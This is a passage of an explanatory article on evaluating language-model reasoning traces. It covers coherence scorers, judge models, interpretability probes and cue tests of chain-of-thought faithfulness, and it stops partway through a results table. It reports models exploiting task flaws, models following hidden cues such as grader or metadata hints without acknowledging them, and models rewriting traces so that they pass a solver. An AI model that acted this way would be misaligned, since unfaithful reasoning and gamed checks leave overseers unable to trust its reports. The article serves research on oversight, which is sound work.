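# Judging AI outputs by their stated reasoning: coherence scores, faithfulness tests and mechanistic interpretability

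## What a model's written reasoning is and what can be scored in it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace might set out intermediate sums; on a medical question, it might list possible diagnoses and rule them out one by one. Evaluators read these traces, or use software to read them, to judge the answer and the system that produced it. They can largely tell from the text whether the steps are coherent, but they need evidence beyond the text to tell whether the steps had anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

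### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. A trace of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The question, trace and answer form a single string, and every new token depends on the tokens before it.

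Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process in two stages. For a model M and a question x, the model first draws a trace c and then an answer ŷ:

c ~ M(· | x)

ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

The bar means "given". The model samples its answer given both the question and the trace, so a different trace could have led to a different answer.

Writing things down also changes what the model can compute. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that pass information through a fixed stack of layers. Within a single run, information only moves up the stack, so a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only as a written token, which enters at the bottom on the next run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to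 pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from complexity theory. It cites a proof that an idealised transformer writing t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Without written tokens, the depth of the computation stays fixed however hard the problem is.

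The argument is strong for hard problems but weak for easy ones, because a model that can do a sum in one run doesn't need written steps and may write them anyway. Korbak and colleagues make this distinction, and add that even on a hard problem some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the trace. They also note that when a model writes steps only because the prompt asks for them, those steps are under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. Developers of "reasoning models" instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and usually leaves the trace unscored. Training then shapes the trace mostly through its contribution to the answer, which gives some reason to trust it more.

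An explanation that a user requests after the answer differs from a trace because it cannot have contributed to that answer. The model samples the explanation e from M(· | x, ŷ), after it has already generated the answer ŷ. A trace comes before the answer, so it could have contributed, but the network may instead compute the answer directly from the question without using the trace.

Users often don't see the raw trace or anything close to it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four things an evaluator might have: the network's internal computation, the raw trace, a summary that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation in the user interface. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that showed how unsure the model was, and make the reasoning look tidier than it was.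 A coherence score for such a summary therefore partly measures the summariser's work.

### Why evaluators turn to the reasoning

An evaluator with an answer key can grade a model on its final answer alone, but the grade is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. As Nwadike and colleagues point out, the model may have seen the question during training or may exploit a shortcut in the test's design. Lee and Hockenmaier's 2025 survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cites ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, in which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with an invalid reasoning trace.

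Often nobody has the correct answers to check an output against, as with a new security audit or a ten-year forecast. An expert who checked the conclusion from scratch would be redoing the work, so the reasoning is the easiest thing to inspect. It can also contain information that the answer does not. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit a flaw in their task, their written reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases like "Let's hack".

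Readers of human experts have the same difficulty. Muehlhauser (2017) used the phrase *reasoning transparency* in a guide to writing analyses for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that readers want to know "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advises analysts to open with their main conclusions, say which considerations matter most to them, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, such as a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim, or a vague impression. One of his sample sentences begins "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrasing he says is rare in scientific papers.

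A language model's reasoning is transparent to the extent that a reader can tell from the written text what supports an answer and how strongly. This idea fits models less well than human analysts. Muehlhauser's advice assumes an author who knows what he read and is willing to say so. He allows for gaps in that knowledge, and in one example he admits to "limited introspective access" to why his brain produced certain probabilities. The gap is much more serious in a model, which can write "I checked this carefully" because such sentences are common in its training text, whether or not anything like a check took place.

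### Five properties of a trace

A trace has *coherence* when each step has what it needs in the question or in earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that reads "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing before it explains the 42. *Validity* means that a step is correct given what precedes it. If someone deletes a middle step from a correct derivation, the next step is still valid because it follows from the question, but the trace is no longer coherent because that step's premise is missing. Coherence also depends more on the reader than validity does. Two research groups that annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed over whether an explanation must state that a part of a thing is present in that thing.

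*Faithfulness* is agreement between the trace and the process that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the trace is to a reader, whatever produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction, which it applies to explanations of model predictions in general. It gives the hypothetical example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. An explanation that convinces the judge but misstates those reasons may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

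Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nonsensical highlighting would make them suspicious of the wrong answers, but the highlights would still misrepresent which words the model used.

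Li and colleagues state more exactly that a single step is faithful only if the network's internal state encodes the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Most faithfulness tests rely on proxies rather than checking this directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It is also better to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information because it approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge.

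*Completeness* is the share of the factors that shaped the answer that the trace mentions. Traces often leave out a factor that changed the answer, and some researchers count every such omission as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava object that the network spreads its computation over many components, so a paragraph of English has to leave most of it out. They argue that an omission alone shows only that the trace is incomplete. That seems logically right, but in practice a trace that omits the decisive factor misleads the reader even if every sentence in it is true.

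Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers studying reasoning traces most often use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps. This is a property of the text, so a high "faithfulness" score in this sense is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### One sum, four traces

A box holds 12 pens. If Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pens, how many does she have left? The answer is 39. The table gives four traces from an imaginary model asked this question, along with a stipulated account of what the network did in each case.

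| Written trace | What the network did | Coherent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. 48 minus 9 is 39." | Multiplied 12 by 4, then subtracted 9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. 48 minus 9 is 39." | Recalled 39 from a copy of the puzzle in its training data and made no use of the written steps | Yes | No |
| "48 minus 9 is 39." | Multiplied 12 by 4 without writing it down, then subtracted 9 | No | Yes |
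| "51 minus 12 is 39." | Recalled 39 from its training data and made no use of the written step | No | No |

The top two traces are identical, so any method that reads only the text, including any coherence score, must give them the same score. The trace "48 minus 9 is 39" does not explain where the 48 comes from, but the network did subtract 9 from 48. The trace is faithful in what it states but incomplete because it omits the multiplication. (Someone who counts omissions as unfaithfulness would put "No" in the last column.) In "51 minus 12 is 39", the 51 has no source in the question and played no part in the network's computation.

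All four traces end in the right answer and contain only true equations, so an evaluator who checked the answer or each equation separately would pass them all. A trace can also be coherent and faithful but invalid. Suppose the network multiplies 12 by 4, gets 46, and writes "Four boxes of 12 make 46 pens. 46 minus 9 is 37." This trace is more useful for debugging than the one that gives correct working for a recalled 39, because it shows that the first step went wrong.

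### Looking inside the model

With a real model, nobody can stipulate the second column, and guessing it from how people do arithmetic is unreliable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person might do this by ordinary carrying. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. If the network had been able to write and had written "carry the one", that would have been a plausible but false description of its method.

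*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out what a network computes by examining its insides. Researchers study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Each layer takes in the activations from the layer below and produces new ones. Labeling single neurons, the smallest units in a layer, by what they respond to mostly fails, so researchers use other tools. The problem, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer.

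A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. If it succeeds on texts not used in the fitting, the information is present in that layer, though the model may not use it.

A probe can detect only what the researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that needs no labels and rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers then work out what a feature represents, for instance from the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model's behaviour.

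A *circuit* is a set of connected internal components that together carry out a computation. Circuits come closest to filling in the second column of the table, but most current methods identify the computation behind one token, and a reasoning trace can contain hundreds of tokens. The circuit researchers find may also be only one of several that produce the behaviour.

*Ablation* is the usual test of whether a component matters. The researcher removes the component, often by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and looks for a change in the output. It is important to compare this change with the effect of removing random components, because removing almost any component can change the output.

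Li and colleagues used both a probe and an ablation on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was looking for vulnerabilities in code. Their probes could tell from the activations whether the trace contained certain reasoning steps, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own trace, so the probes may have picked up only the words in the trace. The ablation was more informative. When the researchers removed the variation in the activations along the direction that one probe had found, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the step mattered to the answer, although the margin over chance was small (p = 0.051).

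All of these methods require access to the network's internals. The developers of many leading models share neither the weights nor the activations, so outside evaluators have only the text.

### Judge models

Traces are long and numerous, so evaluators usually have them read by a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's text. The judge receives the question, the trace and a set of instructions. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three common formats, in which the judge rules on the whole trace, locates the first wrong step, or assesses one step given the question and the steps before it. A judge can also perform narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a trace mentions a particular hint. Zaman and Srivastava used one for this, and it agreed with their own manual labels 80% of the time.

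An error rate of that size matters when the differences under study are small. More fundamentally, a persuasive trace can sway a judge that sees only text, just as it can sway Jacovi and Goldberg's human raters. Nwadike and colleagues therefore prefer mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic or replaying a logged action, and treat judging against a rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence.

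The judges in the security study did badly even with generous help. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the DeepSeek model above, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time; always voting "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the three models in the study, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim that null characters hidden inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Under a stricter rubric that required quotations from the code, the jury rejected nearly everything. The task was hard for people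 too, but two human experts agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either. Stronger judges might do better.

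## Scoring whether the steps follow from one another

A coherence scorer takes a question and a reasoning trace and returns a number for the whole trace or a verdict on each step. In most methods, the evaluator splits the trace into steps, chooses what to check, scores each step and combines the scores. Each of these choices can change the result for the same trace.

### Steps and criteria

Researchers usually treat each sentence or paragraph as a step. But models lay out their traces differently depending on the examples in their training data, so this rule can give large steps for one model and tiny ones for another. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) planted errors in chains of deductive reasoning by swapping content, then compared three ways of splitting the chains into steps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its scorer got 0.38 for detecting the swaps when each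 sentence was a step, 0.28 when each separate claim was a step, and 0.13 when the whole trace was a single step.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort what an evaluator might check into four criteria: validity, coherence, *groundedness* and *utility*. The step that adds an unexplained 42 to 16 fails on coherence. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it, and it has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. In the puzzle about Mia's pens, "each box holds 10 pens" would be ungrounded, while "Mia bought an even number of boxes" is true but has no utility.

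The same false sentence can fail on different criteria depending on the context. Lee and Hockenmaier's example is "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question gives the year of his death as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

Unlike the other criteria, utility can't be judged without some knowledge of the right answer. When a full solution is available, the evaluator can check whether a step is part of it. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step.

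### Comparing sentences

The earliest general-purpose scorers use small language models to compare pairs of sentences. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offer 18 scores between 0 and 1, many of which need only the question and the trace. Some rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For a step hᵢ and a source text with sentences s₁ to s_T, the alignment score is

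align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula takes the cosine between the step and the closest source sentence, then rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. ROSCOE calls the average over all steps "faithfulness", but it only measures how close the trace is to the source text. It is a weak check on the reasoning, since "four boxes of 12 make 46 pens" is about as close to the pen puzzle as the correct sentence.

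Other ROSCOE scores use a natural language inference classifier, which takes two sentences and returns the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. ROSCOE's self-consistency score is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps, so a single contradictory pair can give the whole trace a low score. However, the score doesn't penalize a step that has no basis in the earlier ones, as long as it doesn't contradict another step.

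ReCEval also checks for support by splitting each step into premises and a conclusion, then using the classifier to estimate the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. It then checks the conclusion for contradictions with the question and all earlier conclusions. In one of Prasad and colleagues' examples, a model is asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The model first concludes that the Moon and Earth are both planets, then infers "gravity causes moon to orbit earth" from "gravity causes orbits". Its answer, Earth's gravity, is correct. Prasad and colleagues fault the second step for not first establishing that the Moon orbits Earth, although a lenient reader could take that as given in the question.

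Their third score measures information gain, the amount by which a step makes the trace's final answer easier to predict:

gain(i) = log g(answer | steps 1 to i) − log g′(answer | steps 1 to i−1)

Here g and g′ are separate models that Prasad and colleagues trained. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A step that repeats an earlier one should have a gain near zero. Every step had a positive gain in 73% of human-written chains, compared with 35% to 39% of chains to which the researchers had added a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentence. The score separates the two groups on average, but it would wrongly flag at least one step in about a quarter of the human-written chains.

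### Models that look for errors

A *process reward model* is a language model with a small added component that returns a number for each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Developers can train process reward models on labels from people, who mark each step as right or wrong, which teaches the model to score validity. Or they can use software that has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often it gets the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step's label is 0.75. The automated method is much cheaper, but it measures utility. A wrong step can get a high label because a capable model can recover from it. Lee and Hockenmaier report that models trained on utility were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on validity from the same starting point. Selecting training examples that scored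 well on both validity and utility produced a strong scorer.

ProcessBench, the source of the figure on invalid traces with correct answers, tests this directly. A scorer has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and its accuracy on correct ones (b):

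F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that approves everything has a = 0, so its F1 is 0 even though it is right about every correct solution. A scorer that finds 40% of the errors and approves 90% of the correct solutions gets 0.55.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process reward model, trained without human labels for each step, with a judge model built on the same base model. The judge scored 49.8 out of 100 on grade-school problems and 26.6 on olympiad problems. The process reward model scored 58.3 and 39.8. Training helped, but both models did worse on the olympiad problems, where an evaluator is most likely to need help. Most of these tests use mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends them to science and logic, and labels each error with its type and the reason it is wrong.

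When a judge model does the scoring, the result depends heavily on the rubric. *NeuReasoner* (2026) includes a rubric that restricts the judge to "local validity". The judge looks for arithmetic mistakes, invented values, dropped cases and conclusions that don't follow from the previous step, while a separate check covers circular reasoning. Under the instructions in *OPV* (2025), the verifier should accept a wrong step if the trace later corrects it. Suppose a trace reads "Four boxes of 12 make 46. No, 48. 48 minus 9 is 39." A judge following the *NeuReasoner* rubric should flag the first sentence, while one following the *OPV* instructions should pass the whole trace.

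Reasoning models often correct themselves in this way, and their long traces often include hesitation and backtracking. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics give such traces low marks for steps the model later abandoned. *GPRM* (2026) describes a similar problem with process reward models that see only the steps so far. These models can mistake a detour for the first error when later steps use it and show that it was sound. The paper's own scorer uses both earlier and later steps. This seems right for judging a finished argument, but an evaluator who ignored every corrected mistake would lose information about how unsure the model was.

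### Translating the steps into logic

Some methods use a *solver* instead of a language model to check whether a step follows from earlier statements. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It checks the earlier statements together with the negation of the step, and if they cannot all be true, the step follows.

The trace must first be in logical notation. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, have a language model translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language with "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. The trace contains the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which becomes

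age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

Nothing established so far mentions Charlie's age, so the solver cannot derive this step. The language model then proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With that premise the step follows, and both join the established statements that later steps can use. A step fails if it contradicts those statements, or if the language model can't find premises to support it or can't translate it.

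The example also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. Feng and colleagues write that the method would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15", but the solver should instead find that the step lacks support. The premise only caps Charlie's age at 18, which is compatible with his being 15 or younger. A contradiction would require the translation to include a lower limit on his age as well, such as 17.

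Feng and colleagues tested the method on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of traces that passed and compares their answers with those of all traces.

| Task | Traces that passed | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers among all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
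| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles, but on the biomedical questions it raises the likelihood of a correct answer by only three percentage points. Most traces failed, usually because the method could not find support for a step. When Feng and colleagues stopped the method from supplying missing premises, pass rates fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%. Ordinary written reasoning leaves much unstated, so the solver checks a version of the trace with premises added. A judge model checks whether those premises are acceptable, which brings back some of the unreliability that the solver was meant to remove.

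Other researchers use solvers while the model is still reasoning. In *LogicTrack* (2026), the model must present each step as a context, an explanation and a conclusion, and later steps can use the conclusion as a fact only after the solver has verified it. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses the solver's results as a training signal. It rewards deductions that are both valid and new, because a model rewarded for validity alone could earn reward by restating what it already had. It also penalises contradictions.

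### Combining the step scores

Suppose a scorer gives the five steps of a trace 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The mean of 0.78 looks fairly high, although the minimum of 0.2 suggests that the argument is broken. The product is about 0.15, which is the probability that the whole trace is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are.

The table compares this trace with two other invented ones.

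| Trace | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five steps above | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same five plus 15 steps scoring 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Twenty steps, all scoring 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Padding the trace raises the mean step score without fixing the bad step, so rewarding a high mean encourages longer traces. Multiplying the step scores penalises length even when every step looks good. That is appropriate if the scores are probabilities, but many scorers return numbers that nobody has checked against actual error rates.

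Prasad and colleagues use the minimum step score because they argue that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. ROSCOE does the same for contradictions but averages the alignment scores. The minimum suits a proof, in which one false step can invalidate everything after it, but it depends on a single score, which may be wrong. If a scorer wrongly marks 2% of good steps as bad, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one step as bad in 87% of flawless 100-step traces.

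None of these rules accounts for whether the other steps depend on the third. If they do, 0.2 is a fair score for the trace, but if the third step was an aside, the argument may be fine without it. An evaluator could map which steps cite which and ignore the asides, but this would show only how the written argument depends on each step. Even a correct map may not identify the steps that mattered to the model's answer. For most purposes it is better to report the position of the first bad step alongside any overall score, so that readers can check it.

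### How well the scorers work

Researchers validate a scorer by checking whether it gives lower scores to worse traces. They can ask people to label real traces, or damage good ones by planting errors or shuffling the steps. Shuffling is an easy way to make a trace incoherent because it puts some steps before the premises they need, but this kind of failure is probably rare in real traces.

The usual measure of a scorer's success is Somers' D, which is the probability that a randomly chosen clean trace scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, minus the probability that it scores lower. A D of 0 is chance, 1 means the scorer always scores the clean trace higher, and 0.5 means it does so 75% of the time if there are no ties.

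Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in half of the reference solutions from six datasets. ROSCOE's alignment scores reached a D of between 0.76 and 1.00, with the 1.00 coming from a dataset on which the repetition scores caught every duplicated step. These figures are flattering because each is the best result across several scores and types of error. On real traces that experts had labelled, the same family of scores reached between 0.34 and 0.58. ReCEval showed a similar drop, from 0.89 for detecting planted hallucinations to 0.36 for overall quality and 0.25 for logical errors on real solutions to grade-school maths problems.

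The same score can also mean different things on different datasets. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95, which separated clean from damaged traces on one dataset, would mark almost every trace in another as damaged, including the clean ones. An evaluator can't tell whether a ROSCOE score of 0.9 is good for a medical trace without first seeing the scores that good and bad medical traces receive.

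Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, retested several scorers under harder conditions. They had five models write step-by-step assessments of 8,600 political claims, then damaged each trace in up to six of 14 ways. ROSCOE's correlation with the amount of damage, averaged across its components, was between 0.06 and 0.10. ReCEval and a judge-model method from 2024 stayed below 0.06. The researchers' own scorer, MarODE, did best, at 0.24 to 0.29, which corresponds to ranking about 63% of pairs correctly. When three experts rated 600 other traces, MarODE's correlation with their ratings was between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the dataset.

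Some of this weakness may come from the test, which treats every kind of damage as equally harmful and ignores how good the traces were beforehand. Nandi and colleagues also designed both the test and the winning scorer. Still, a scorer that does almost perfectly on one set of planted errors and close to chance on another has probably learned to detect particular errors more than to judge reasoning. MarODE is also limited, because its coherence component rewards traces in which neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do, and a trace can meet that standard even if every inference in it is wrong.

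A scorer's skill on one criterion also doesn't always carry over to another. In results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected, models that were good at spotting contradictory steps were usually also good at spotting missing premises, but performance on groundedness was a much weaker predictor of performance on validity. One classifier of the kind that ROSCOE and ReCEval use did well on groundedness but trailed judge models by more than ten points on validity.

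### Coherence during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, but developers often claim that it also improves the reasoning. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tried to measure whether it does. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on about 7,500 grade-school maths problems. GRPO samples several responses to each question (five in this study) and makes the model more likely to produce the ones that scored better than the rest of the group. It gives every token in a response the same credit, so it doesn't reward good steps within a response more than bad ones.

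The researchers then had GPT-4o translate each response into first-order logic and tag any false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes or badly formatted answers. They called a trace coherent if it had no tags, so their definition covers validity as well as coherence. In one example they gave GPT-4o, a response correctly works out that Alice paid $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, then states a price of $15 each without showing the division. That response gets a "false rule" tag, while one that shows the division passes.

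On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% for the original model. On problems that both models solved, training also improved coherence, which reached up to 96%. (When the researchers sampled 4 or 16 responses to a problem, one correct response without tags was enough.)

The 0% is true by definition, because Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was correct, and the original model got all of these problems wrong. The comparison on problems that both models solved is fairer, but it relies on GPT-4o, which was a poor tagger. It agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time on a test set with 100 clean responses and 25 for each type of error. If those types are the four listed above, a tagger that labeled every response clean would have scored 50%. The prompt also told GPT-4o not to flag an error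 when in doubt, which would tend to raise the coherence figures for both models.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make traces more coherent without making them correct. That may well be true, but their experiment can't show it, because they didn't measure coherence in traces with wrong answers. Their results are modest evidence that one small model's correct solutions became more coherent. They cite earlier experiments that give more direct evidence of a gap between reasoning and answers. Those experiments trained models on worked examples of maze problems, where a program can check the whole trace, and found no correlation between a valid trace and a correct answer.

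### When sound steps make an unsound argument

Another example from the GPT-4o prompt shows how a trace can pass a check on each step and still fail. The problem is to find how many of 200 surveyed students like basketball or chess, given that 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. The response calculates that 80 students like basketball and 60 like chess, then adds them to get 140. Each calculation is correct, but the 40 students who like both are counted twice, so the right answer is 100. To catch the mistake, a checker has to consider what the sum is supposed to represent.

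Circular arguments have a similar structure. One step in a trace might be that a company is reliable because its reports are accurate, and a later step that its reports are accurate because the company is reliable. Each step is reasonable given the other, so a judge using the *NeuReasoner* rubric for local validity would have to accept both. A trace can also start from a false premise and contain only valid steps after it. A solver will accept all of those steps, because it tests whether conclusions follow from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

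Uncertainty accumulates across steps even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a forecast has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it. A reader might accept each step individually, but the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To detect an overconfident conclusion, a scorer has to combine the probabilities and compare the result with the confidence stated in the conclusion.

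### Why reading the text cannot establish faithfulness

A better scorer could catch all of these failures, but it still couldn't determine whether a trace is faithful. It couldn't distinguish the two traces for the pen puzzle, for example, because their text is identical. Coherent traces might be faithful more often than incoherent ones, but someone would have to measure faithfulness another way to find out.

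Gaps in a trace are somewhat more informative than coherence, which can't show that the written account is true. If a trace uses the number 48 without explaining it, and the model's answer depends on that number, something unwritten must have produced the 48. A gap can therefore show that the account is incomplete.

ReCEval's information gain measures how much each step helps a separate model reading the trace to predict the answer. A high gain therefore means that the step would help a reader guess the answer, whether or not the original model used it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a chain may not reflect the model's internal reasoning and leave the question open.

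Feng and colleagues found that a model's reasoning traces can pass VeriCoT's checks more often with little change in the accuracy of its answers. When a trace failed, they showed Claude the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. With feedback from the solver alone, pass rates rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on the logic puzzles, from 25.3% to 33.4% on the biomedical questions and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on the logic puzzles and rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two. Some revisions may have fixed real reasoning mistakes, but a model that can rewrite a trace to satisfy a solver can also write a coherent justification for an answer it reached some other way.

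## Testing whether the model mentions what changed its answer

An evaluator can't tell from a trace alone what produced an answer, but she can introduce an influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. A *cue test* does this by adding a hint towards one option of a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the switch, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits that likely cause. The test doesn't require access to weights or activations, so outside researchers can run it on any model whose traces they can read.

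### How the test works

The evaluator first asks the question plainly and records the answer. She then picks one of the other options, usually at random, adds a cue that points to it, and asks again. If the answer stays the same or moves to some third option, she discards the case. For the cases that remain, a judge model or a keyword search checks whether the trace acknowledges the cue. The result is the *acknowledgement rate*:

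acknowledgement rate = (answers that moved to the cued option and whose trace acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that moved to the cued option)

Zaman and Srivastava tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 500 science questions with three different cues, each pointing to an answer option. The professor cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the option. The metadata cue put the option in XML tags, as if it came with the question's file. The third cue used black squares to mark the right options in some worked examples and the cued option in the real question.

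| Cue | Answers that moved to the cued option | Traces that acknowledged the cue | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 292 | 59 | 20% |
| Metadata | 488 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Black squares | 27 | 0 | 0% |

The metadata cue changed 98% of the answers, and almost none of the traces mentioned it. The result for black squares is much weaker evidence, because models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by counting switches to uncued options. Suppose there were 20 of these, spread over the two remaining options of each question. Then about 10 of the 27 switches to the cued option were probably also due to chance, and we wouldn't expect their traces to mention the squares. Including them understates how often the model mentions a cue that changed its answer.

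### What models acknowledge

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts by, for example, suggesting an answer or arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, these biases shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning traces rarely mentioned them.

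Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the test on models that developers had trained to reason, using six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, after an adjustment for chance switches. Both models were released in early 2025. Further reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When training rewarded exploiting a cue, the models learned to exploit it but did not become more likely to mention it.

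Whether a hint is right or wrong seems to strongly affect whether a model mentions it. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones, possibly because a harmful hint conflicts with its own working and so gives it something to write about. The helpful hints did have an effect, since DeepSeek-R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. Leaving them out therefore seems hard to justify, even if the model might have solved the puzzles without them.

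In *Lie to Me*, the broadest test so far, Young (2026) ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue pointing to wrong answers. One cue only reordered the options, so it added no text to acknowledge. The other five changed the answer in about a third of their runs (10,276). Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer.

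| Cue | What the added text claimed | Answers moved | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
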